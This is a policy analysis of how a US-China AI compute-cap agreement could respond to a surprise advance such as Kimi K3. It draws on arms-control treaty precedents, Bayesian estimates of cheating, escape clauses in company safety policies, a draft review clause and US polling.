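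An unofficial early estimate put K3 exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, as thezvi points out, and none of the figures above shows that it was a sudden leap. The gap had narrowed at about the rate that extending the line would have predicted. The parties could publish a forecast of each other's progress every few months and treat a new model as a surprise only if it lands well above the forecast. This would have filtered out most of the alarm about K3.

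Some caution is still warranted because AI was improving faster in 2026 than in 2025, so a five-month lead now represents more progress than it used to. In September the China scholar Samm Sacks still called the gap "narrow and fragile" in Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Public models may also be a poor guide to private ones, and outsiders cannot know what Chinese developers have not yet released.

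### Estimating the compute

Suppose the tests confirm that a model is as good as it looks. The next step is to estimate how much compute went into it. For the initial training, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, a small share of the total in K3. During launch week, thezvi inferred that K3 had about 50 billion active parameters. The model card Moonshot AI published with the weights gives 104 billion, so any estimate based on the earlier figure would have been too low by about half.

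The number of training tokens is still unknown, and Nvidia lists it as undisclosed. The initial training would have taken about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP if Moonshot used 15 trillion tokens, or about 1.9 × 10^25 if it used 30 trillion. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow K3 in the first case but not the second, and nobody outside Moonshot could tell from the model alone which was true. These estimates also leave out reinforcement learning, which could push a borderline model over the cap.

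Intelligence about a country's chips cannot fill this gap alone. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. Even at the low end of that range, the chips could do 10^26 FLOP in about four days if they were all in one place. Audited records of declared chips would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it.

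Moonshot was probably short of computing power. Early users found access to K3 patchy and the model slow, although heavy demand could also explain that. Feith reports that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that limited access to advanced chips is the main constraint on their ambitions. He was arguing for tighter export controls, but Chinese executives have little reason to invent a shortage that makes their companies look weak. If Parrack is right about compute, such a shortage makes a rival less dangerous. But signs of a shortage are only weak evidence against cheating, because a state hiding chips would also want its companies to look short of them.

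### Sorting the surprise

The test results and the compute estimate together often point to one explanation. If a model does well on famous tests and badly on private ones, the advance is probably smaller than it looks. Uneven skills may be a sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for K3's weakness at hacking. Anthropic's Fable refuses many hacking requests, so a developer that trained on its answers would pick up its other skills more easily than hacking.

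If the capability is real and the recorded compute is too small to explain it, the developer has either found a better method or hidden a training run. Inspectors can test the first possibility. Moonshot attributed part of K3's improvement to changes that made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous generation. Under an agreement, inspectors could train two small models, one with the old methods and one with the new, and see whether the claimed gain appears. Some methods work well only at large scale, so the absence of a gain would not prove that the developer had lied, but its presence would be strong evidence in the developer's favour.

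K3's advance probably came from a much larger model, better methods and some copying. When a surprise has several likely causes, the panel should report all of them, with a rough probability for each, because naming only one will push governments towards a single response.

### How likely is cheating?

A worked example shows how the evidence should change a government's mind. All the inputs are invented. Suppose officials initially think there is a 5% chance that the rival is cheating. A startling model then appears. They judge that such a model had a 50% chance of appearing if the rival was cheating and a 10% chance if it was not. The chance of cheating is now

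(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.025 / 0.120 ≈ 21%

The model is five times as likely to appear if the rival cheated as if it did not, but cheating is still improbable because it was so improbable beforehand. A minister who heard only "five times as likely" could easily conclude that the rival probably cheated.

Auditors then check the rival's records and find that they account for all the compute the model seems to have needed. Suppose this would happen 20% of the time if the rival was cheating, since some cheats can forge records, and 90% of the time if it was not. Now the chance is

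(0.208 × 0.2) / (0.208 × 0.2 + 0.792 × 0.9) ≈ 5.5%

After the audit, the estimated chance of cheating is almost back to where it started. If the records had failed to account for the compute, the chance would have risen to about 68%. That would be a good reason to demand a site visit, but it would still be below the 79% that Gan's values imply a government should require before restarting its own programme. If a cheat would refuse the visit 60% of the time and an honest party 20%, a refusal would then raise the chance to 86%.

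The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. Officials who began at 20% would reach 56% after the release and fall only to 22% after the clean audit. The parties could reduce disagreement by writing down their starting estimates before any surprise, when nobody has a particular answer to defend.

How much an audit reveals also depends on how hard the records are to forge. If a cheat could produce clean records 90% of the time, the same as an honest party, the audit would not distinguish between them and the chance would stay at 21%. Good verification therefore helps an innocent party as well as its rivals, because the innocent party can't clear its name without it.

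### The Standing Consultative Commission and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission for this sort of dispute in 1972, under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited defences against nuclear missiles. Either side could use the commission to raise doubts about the other's compliance. Each country appointed a commissioner and a deputy, supported by military and technical advisers. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year and kept its proceedings private unless both sides agreed otherwise, so a government could change what it was doing without publicly admitting fault.

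The commission resolved several problems in the 1970s. American officials complained that the Soviet Union seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, and the activity soon stopped. Soviet officials objected to shelters that hid American missile silos from satellites during building work, and the United States made the shelters smaller.

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a much harder case. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction in central Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, but this one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

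The commission could not settle the dispute. The Reagan administration publicly called the radar a violation, and Moscow complained in turn about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1987 the Soviet Union let American congressmen visit the unfinished site, and it halted construction soon afterwards. In 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar, and its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

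The ABM Treaty survived a real violation, a Soviet radar, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences. The United States could be patient because the radar was years from working and would not, on its own, have given the Soviet Union an effective defence. The dispute lasted about six years. An AI dispute of that length would be pointless if a rival could overtake a paused leader in 4.4 months.

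An AI commission should therefore copy the private meetings and permanent staff but add deadlines. Thirty days is long enough for a developer to produce its records and for inspectors to visit a site. The other side could treat a failure to answer by then as evidence of cheating, like the refused visit in the example, but should not treat it as proof. The existing US-China incident channel could carry the first questions, but it has no technical staff to judge the answers.

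Neither government has an office ready to do this work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has people with both authority and the ability to test models. CAISI's agreements with American developers are voluntary, and China has no body with a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks. A US-China dialogue in Geneva in 2024 relied on diplomats and general security staff, and it did not continue under the next American president.

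CAISI is also exposed to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations, according to Asia Society. The K3 results still came out in July. An agreement could set publication dates for evaluations in advance, making it harder for a government to withhold an inconvenient result. China would probably not trust American tests in any case, so both countries should run the same agreed tests separately and compare the scores.

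### Weighing delay against a false alarm

By Gan's values, a country loses 1.5 units if it leaves a working agreement over a false alarm, but only 0.4 if it never responds to a real breakout. The threshold for restarting is therefore high, at a 79% probability that the breakout is real, which is a strong argument for taking a few weeks to investigate.

People who think a race would be fairly safe will disagree. If the chance that a race ends in catastrophe were 20% instead of 40%, then by the same arithmetic, a race would be worth 1.6 instead of 1.0, and a government should restart its programme once it is about 47% sure of cheating. So two officials who agree on all the evidence about a rival's model may still disagree about what to do, because they differ on how dangerous racing is.

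Delay also does more harm against a stronger rival. A 45-day assessment uses about an eighth of a 12-month response window but a third of a 4.4-month one. The parties can limit the harm by making easily reversed preparations, such as tightening security around their models and planning how to move staff and chips back to research. They should avoid public accusations during this period. The White House accused Moonshot of distillation one day before the first government test results on K3 came out.

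A party that is cheating gains from every extra week, so it will dispute the test procedures and ask for another round. A party that has made a lawful discovery also gains, because the cap stays the same while talks continue. Companies that sell chips or services to the rival have a commercial reason to hope the matter stays unresolved.

Other people benefit if the alarm continues. thezvi, who opposes using Chinese releases as an argument against AI regulation, lists those who want another "DeepSeek moment": advocates of open models, people who would like to see OpenAI and Anthropic fail, and opponents of rules that might slow American companies. Supporters of export controls can use the same alarm to argue for restrictions. Investors who have bet against chip shares would also profit, and testing institutes may get bigger budgets while governments are frightened.

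The parties cannot keep all these interests out of the debate, but they can require members of the expert panel to declare their investments and employers. They can also make extensions harder to get. Anyone who wants more time, whether to keep investigating or to keep an accusation open, should have to name the record, test or site visit they are waiting for and the date they expect it.

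## Writing clauses for suspension, adjustment and withdrawal

Once the parties have some idea of what a surprise was, they need to know how they may lawfully respond. Escape clauses settle this in advance, but some put much more of an agreement at risk than others.

| Kind of exit | What a party may do | Main precedent | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Leave altogether | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Three months |
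| | | ABM Treaty, 1972 | Six months |
| Temporary suspension | Stop meeting some obligations while the treaty stays in force | London Naval Treaty, 1936, in wartime | Prompt notice |
| Proportionate adjustment | Exceed a limit by as much as its security requires | London Naval Treaty, 1936, if an outsider exceeded the limits | Three months |
| Fixed expiry | Let the agreement lapse on a set date | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years |
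| Changed circumstances | Seek to end a treaty because conditions have changed radically | Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, 1969 | Normally three months |

### Withdrawal for extraordinary events

Under the NPT, a member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must describe those events to the other members and the UN Security Council. The ABM Treaty used nearly the same words. Under both treaties, the member alone decides whether events meet this standard.

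North Korea is the only country to have used the NPT's withdrawal clause. It gave notice in March 1993, when international inspectors were demanding access to two suspicious sites, and suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and argued that only one day of the notice period remained. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Finke recounts. Many NPT members still do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

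In 1993 the notice period gave American diplomats three months to start talks that led to a freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme, but it made no difference in 2003, when North Korea's government had already decided to withdraw.

The American exit from the ABM Treaty was more orderly. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left six months later. He said the treaty hindered defences against missiles from terrorists and "rogue" states, and did not accuse Russia of cheating or of any surprising advance. Russia called the decision a mistake, but the two countries signed a new nuclear arms treaty before the notice ran out. If a gradual change in threats counts as an extraordinary event, a startling AI model would too.

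### What the law of treaties adds

A treaty with no exit clause is hard to leave lawfully. The Vienna Convention allows withdrawal if all the parties consent, or if they evidently meant to permit it. It also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke suggests that this test might be met if a non-party had a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

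Claiming that a rival's advance was unforeseen would be a weak basis for leaving an AI agreement, because anyone negotiating one will have thought about such advances. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Hungary, which had tried to abandon a treaty on building dams on the Danube, partly because of advances in environmental knowledge. The court said these advances were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty had clauses to accommodate them. A better AI training method is much the same kind of change.

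The Convention is more helpful after a serious breach, which entitles the other side to suspend or end the treaty. But the usual procedure gives the accused country three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. The United States accepts much of the Convention as customary law but has never ratified it. The parties to an AI agreement would therefore do better to write their own rules.

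Those rules should protect monitoring. In February 2023 Russia alleged American non-compliance and suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, even though the treaty had no suspension clause. Russia said it would keep to the limits on warheads, but it refused inspections and stopped exchanging data. An AI agreement should instead keep inspectors in place even if a party suspends its compute cap. The suspension would still alarm the party's rival, but the rival could see how far the party had gone. Without inspectors, the rival could not confirm that the party was keeping the cap even if it was.

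### The escalator clause of 1936

The best precedent for a measured response to a surprise is the London Naval Treaty of 1936, which Britain, France and the United States signed after Japan had walked out of the talks. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy did not accept it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose without any signatory having to leave the treaty.

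Article 25, known as the escalator clause, covered larger ships built by outsiders. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* gives the full text, which worked in four steps:

- If a non-party authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, any party could exceed them "if, and to the extent to which" its security required.
- It had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why.
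- All the parties then had to consult and try to keep the departures to a minimum.
- After three months, every party could exceed the limits for the rest of the treaty's term, unless they had agreed otherwise.

Another article let parties change their yearly building plans after other changes of circumstances, but it specifically excluded construction by another party within the limits as a reason for doing so. An AI agreement could use the same rule to stop a party from treating a lawful discovery as grounds for leaving.

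Before the treaty came into force, British officials wanted to warn Japan against doing anything that would make other powers invoke the escalator clause and "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department. A more reassuring precedent was Japan's use of a similar clause in the London treaty of 1930 to keep some old submarines. The State Department accepted Japan's right to be the sole judge of whether it needed them.

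The test came in 1938, when reports suggested that Japan was building battleships above the limit. Japan refused to reveal its plans on 12 February, as ibiblio's *EVENTS LEADING UP TO WORLD WAR II* records. On 8 March, Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State, told the embassy in London that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship above the limits (Hull, 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). He relied instead on Japan's refusal to provide information, and wanted no upper limit on American ships or guns.

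Britain and the United States invoked the clause at the end of March. Britain said in its note that it had to treat the reports as substantially correct because Japan would not deny them, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*. Japanese naval circles answered that a weaker navy could not do without secrecy. France declined to use the clause unless another European power exceeded the limit. Papers Past's *NAVAL EXPANSION* reported that The Times saw a "bare possibility" that the three months' "breathing space" would make larger ships unnecessary.

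After the consultations, the three governments agreed on 30 June 1938 to a new limit of 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch limit on guns. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that the new tonnage was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the others would accept, and that Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard, 1938). Italy joined in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

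The suspicion about Japan was correct. In November 1937 Japan had begun building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The three governments had acted on weak evidence and underestimated the threat. The United States had wanted no limit on ship size, but their clause led to a new limit 29% above the old one. War broke out in Europe 14 months later, so nobody can say how long the new limit would have lasted.

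### Why an exit can keep an agreement together

Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner explained the logic of such clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, governments promise each other low tariffs without knowing how strongly their own industries will demand protection later. Under a rigid agreement, a government facing unusually strong pressure breaks its promise and cooperation collapses. An escape clause lets that government raise tariffs temporarily if it accepts a penalty, then return to the agreement. Governments are also more willing to sign an agreement with an escape clause, because any of them might need it later.

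Governments will constantly use an escape clause if they lose nothing by doing so, but they will never use it if they would lose more than by breaking the agreement.

An escape clause can save an agreement after a large shock, but it sacrifices some compliance after moderate ones. Suppose a party would lose 1.5 units if the agreement collapsed, the difference between cooperating and racing in Gan's model, but only 0.5 if it used the clause. If a surprise makes exceeding the cap worth 2 units, the party will break an agreement that has no clause, whereas if there is one, the party will use it and the agreement will survive. If the surprise makes exceeding the cap worth only 1 unit, the party would comply without a clause but will use one if it is available. Setting the loss from using the clause closer to 1.5 would preserve more compliance, but the parties would risk setting it too high.

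Barbara Koremenos makes a related case for fixed terms in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). States that are unsure how an agreement will work out are more willing to join if they can renegotiate after some experience of it. In 1968, several countries without nuclear weapons did not want to renounce them forever, so the NPT initially ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

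The main objection to an exit clause is that it invites opportunism. A government may sign to slow its rival, keep a team ready, and leave as soon as a surprise breakthrough gives it an excuse. Its rival, expecting this, keeps a team ready too. Every promise then looks provisional, and companies will plan for the day the limits end. North Korea, for example, took the benefits of membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then left.

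Withdrawals are still rare. Finke surveyed nine treaties on arms and the environment, and in four of them no member has ever used the withdrawal clause. This is only mildly reassuring because few of those treaties restricted a technology as valuable as AI. A stronger reply is that a sovereign state can leave regardless of what the text says. The clause mostly affects whether it leaves openly, with notice and reasons, or cheats.

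A more serious weakness of the comparison with trade is that suspending an AI agreement is harder to reverse than raising a tariff. Developers keep what they learn during a suspension, and copies of a model's weights are easy to hide. An AI agreement therefore needs narrower grounds for suspension and withdrawal than a trade agreement, and it should permit preparations for training before it permits training.

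### How much notice to require

None of the treaties Finke surveyed defines a success condition that would end the treaty. They mostly cover how a dissatisfied member may leave. Finke proposes a five-year compute cap, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it lapse. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

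Finke derives the four-month notice period from a scenario in which a non-party that was well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so a party that gives notice when building starts will be free of the cap by the time the non-party is ready to train. About 28% of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied had shorter notice periods.

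This reasoning leaves little room for delay. If intelligence agencies take six weeks to notice the construction, the party is freed six weeks late. An outsider that finds a better way to use chips it already has would not need to build anything. Finke acknowledges that construction times may change and good monitoring of outsiders' chips would alter the calculation.

Four months also looks long compared with some of the response windows in Gan's model. It is well within the 12-month baseline, but it takes up nearly all of the 4.4 months available against a rival with equal compute, and it exceeds the 2.4 months left if that rival appears a year into the pause. A party that had to wait out the notice period before responding to a violation could lose its position by complying with the law.

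Notice also protects the parties that stay. Without it, a government could prepare in secret, announce its withdrawal and start a large training run the next day. Four months gives the others time to restart their own programmes, as long as they have kept the staff and chips. That seems about right for an ordinary withdrawal, but a party responding to a proven violation should not have to wait.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no non-party could realistically develop frontier AI. The evidence is the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which no party could leave before the end of 1936, and the disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. If the parties have no outside rival to fear, they have less need for a way out and more to gain from a firm commitment.

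But the Washington treaty was less rigid than this suggests, because it required a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. It also shows the danger of a fixed date. Under the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, notice from one party would end the treaty for all. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. Removing the withdrawal clause also does not protect against a surprise by another party, which is the main danger if the United States and China are both members. The two countries would still need a way to adjust the cap. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, it would rise nearly 7,800-fold over Finke's five-year term.

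Scher and colleagues make withdrawal much harder. Their agreement has unlimited duration, and a party may leave for the same extraordinary events as under the NPT, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must help the others make sure it can't build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. The other parties could still use force against it afterwards as a last resort.

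The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. Scher and colleagues concede that the duty to surrender equipment goes beyond any precedent they readily found. They justify this duty by arguing that one country's departure might lead others to follow it into a race.

These terms would not work for the United States or China, though they might deter a small country. A government that wants to leave because its rival has surprised it will not give up its chips first. It would more likely stay and cheat, or leave in open breach of the agreement. By Rosendorff and Milner's reasoning, no government would use the exit, because doing so would be worse for it than breaking the agreement.

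### Rival clauses in company safety frameworks

Two American developers have written escape clauses into their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need, has provided since April 2025 that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at once.

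The clause was still in force well into 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the 2025 version to a new model. It is unclear whether the rewritten framework will keep the clause, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause so far.

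Anthropic ties its restraint to its competitors more directly. The 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a clause on "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

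A rival's surprise advance could therefore end Anthropic's delay immediately, before anyone had tested the rival's model. Anthropic alone decides whether it still has a lead, and Kimi K3 surprised Anthropic's chief executive eight days after this version took effect. The company does not appear to have invoked the clause publicly. Anthropic says in the July text that the situation that motivated the policy, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue, "has not yet arisen".

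Anthropic argues in its defence that a developer that stops alone loses its influence and leaves the least careful companies to set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary from inside the company, adds that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about these limits is better than retaining promises the company would not follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

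Both are looser than the 1936 clause. Neither requires consultation with competitors, a waiting period or a return to the old standard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions that limit how far the company can lower its standard, but its leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. If every developer may lower its standard to just above that of the least careful one, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

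Another part of Anthropic's policy would be more useful in a treaty. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have contained the risks, Anthropic promises to match their safeguards and to delay its own work until it can do so. News about rivals can then increase restraint as well as reduce it. The promise has little force without verification, because a company that lacks evidence about its competitors never has to keep it.

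### A draft clause for a surprise advance

The following draft combines the consultation and limited departures of 1936 with the faster deadlines of Scher and colleagues. They would require an accused party to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The other numbers in the draft are judgements that negotiators would have to revise.

1. A party may open a review if agreed tests place a new model at least three months ahead of the latest joint forecast, or if it has credible evidence of training above the cap.
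2. The party responsible for the model must acknowledge the request within 36 hours, reply within five days, and provide its training records and access to the site within 30 days.
3. All limits and inspections stay in force during the review. Parties may reserve staff and chips for a response but may not start a training run above the cap.
4. A joint panel reports the likely causes by day 45, or as soon as inspectors confirm a violation. No party can block the report.
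5. The other parties may then respond as the table below allows. Inspectors monitor every response.
6. A party may withdraw with four months' notice once the review is over. It may withdraw immediately if another party has not ended a confirmed violation within 30 days.

| Finding | Evidence required | Permitted response | Automatic end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful gain in efficiency | Audited records, and a small-scale test of the method | One supervised training run to match the new model; a lower cap for runs that use the new method | The run ends when it matches the model, or after 120 days |
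| Violation | Undeclared chips, false records or an illegal run, confirmed by inspectors | Immediate training up to the level of the illegal run | 90 days, unless inspectors confirm that the violation continues |
| Unclear, because a party withheld records or access | Tests that show a real advance, and a missed deadline | Training up to the level that the tests show | 60 days, or when the party provides access |
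| Advance by a non-party | Tests by both sides | An equal rise in every party's cap | When tests show that the parties have caught up |
| Exaggerated claim | Tests that show no unusual advance | None | Immediately |

The third row is based on the case of 1938, when Japan's silence was the best evidence available. It allows only a short and limited response, because an innocent party may also have secrets to protect. The rule against blocking the report also matters because, in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself.

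### Testing the clause on a lawful discovery

Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and a Chinese developer releases a model that would have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train with known methods. The United States opens a review. China's records show that the training run used 10^25 FLOP, and a small-scale test confirms that the new method is about four times as efficient. On day 45 the panel reports a lawful discovery.

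American developers do not know the method, so they have to exceed the cap to match the model. The clause allows them one run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which 13,000 H100 chips could complete in roughly five weeks. By about day 80, the two countries again have equally capable models. From then on, any run that uses the new method is capped at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so it can produce a model only as capable as the original cap was meant to allow. China has kept its model after leading for less than three months, and neither country has left the agreement.

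The clause is weak here because the lower cap applies only to the new method. The cap therefore works only if hiding a discovery is a violation that code reviews can catch.

The other weakness is that each discovery leaves both countries with a more capable model than the cap was meant to permit. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, a fourfold gain would arrive roughly every nine months, and the agreement would only slow the race. The parties could prevent this by making the discoverer retire its model, but it would probably refuse. Continued gains in capability may be acceptable if the alternative is the collapse of the agreement, but not to anyone who believes that the next step up could be catastrophic.

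### Testing the clause on a proven violation

Suppose American intelligence finds an undeclared Chinese data centre, and on day 20 inspectors confirm that it was used to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. The United States may begin a matching run that day. If it had to give four months' notice, it could not respond until almost five months after the discovery, too late against a rival with equal compute. With 12 months' notice, it would miss even the window in Gan's baseline case. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by letting parties act against a violator without withdrawing, but the strongest action they allow is an attack.

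A right to match the illegal model does not by itself deter cheating, because the cheat may still have a head start. So China should also have to place the hidden chips under inspection, delete the model and accept closer monitoring. The United States should be allowed to keep its matching model, because inspectors can't be sure that China has deleted every copy of its weights.

If China complies, the right to train above the cap lapses after 90 days and both countries return to the old limit. If China has not ended the violation within 30 days, the United States may leave at once. By then, a violator that had used its model to speed up its research might be too far ahead for any clause to restore the balance. The permitted response would work only if inspectors found the site early and the United States had the chips and staff to begin on day 20.

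## Preparing the public, legislators and markets

The review in the draft clause would take up to 45 days, but a president may have to comment on a rival's new AI system the same afternoon. Voters, legislators, investors and companies can all press for a response, even if the system has barely changed the strategic balance. Judging by Gan's model, public anger alone could end an agreement. Governments can try to reduce this pressure before a surprise happens. It is harder to reduce afterwards, as President Eisenhower found in 1957.

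### Who would press a leader to leave

Opponents of restraint already argue, even without a surprise advance, that it could lose America its lead. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, names President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks among those who have said this about regulation. Days after Amodei published his pacing plan, Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that America could win either by supplying the open model everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that the plan threatened both. A surprise advance would give legislators who already believe this a reason to demand withdrawal immediately.

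Companies would have a more direct interest. If a foreign competitor overtakes a company bound by a cap, the capped company's executives can blame the treaty instead of their own research. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that chief executives, investors and technology companies had been promoting the idea of a do-or-die race, while 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time.

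Share prices add to the pressure because they turn a technical event into national news. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, put the one-day loss in American technology shares after R1 at $1 trillion. It nonetheless argued that R1 was not a strategic turning point, since Western companies knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and had more computing power. It also suggested that China might gain a real lead gradually, by using cheap AI across its economy. Such a lead would matter more than R1 did, but it might not cause a sudden panic.

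### What Americans tell pollsters

Most voters do not seem to be pushing for a race. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slowly. Even among Republicans, 54% said too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half of all adults rated competing with China as highly important, compared with about 80% for keeping AI under human control.

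Stronger measures are popular too. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. In 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found that 67% favoured a temporary pause, but the question did not mention China.

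Most voters still favor caution when pollsters mention China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz reports that in an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In a Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, but 79% also wanted American AI to be more advanced than other countries' (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

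An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a campaign group, is the most useful for judging how the public might react to a shock, because it asked the same question before and after respondents considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. The share who wanted the fastest possible development rose by 14 points to 33%, while half still wanted limits. The China argument evidently changes some minds, though a few minutes in a survey are a weak substitute for weeks of alarming news.

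None of these polls asked about a case where China had just made a surprise advance under an agreement. Answers also depend on the alternatives a poll offers. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules. The institute is close to advocates of AI regulation, but it published its full question wording.

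A bigger reason for caution is that few people base their vote on AI. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 voters. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked it among their top two issues. A president who left an agreement would therefore disappoint a majority that might not punish him, while satisfying companies and legislators who were paying close attention.

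Many American voters might not be surprised to hear that China had caught up in AI. In June 2026, before Kimi K3 came out, 36% of Americans thought China was ahead and only 12% thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Most tests showed the United States ahead. To the 36%, that news would mean the United States was doing better than they had thought.

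### Whether voters punish restraint or broken promises

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the support a leader loses by making a commitment and not keeping it. Michael Tomz measured them in an experiment with 1,127 American adults, reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). Of those who read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, 33% disapproved, compared with 49% of those who read about a president who threatened to intervene and then did nothing.

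Later work suggests that a president leaving an AI agreement could avoid much of this loss. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), found that voters were much more forgiving when a president said new information had changed his mind. A rival's surprise advance would give a president that excuse. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) found that part of the apparent penalty for empty threats comes from people who disliked the threat itself.

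Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) studied a trade agreement, which is closer to a treaty. Telling people that a policy would break the agreement mainly influenced those without strong views on trade. Many Americans may also lack strong views on AI, so a formal promise could influence them, provided somebody reminds them of it.

Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) that Americans were more willing to accept conciliation with a rival when the president had a hawkish reputation. A president known for toughness on China might therefore find it easier to stay in an agreement after a shock. This is an extrapolation, because no experiment appears to have tested whether voters punish a leader for keeping an AI limit while a rival advances.

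### What Eisenhower knew about Sputnik

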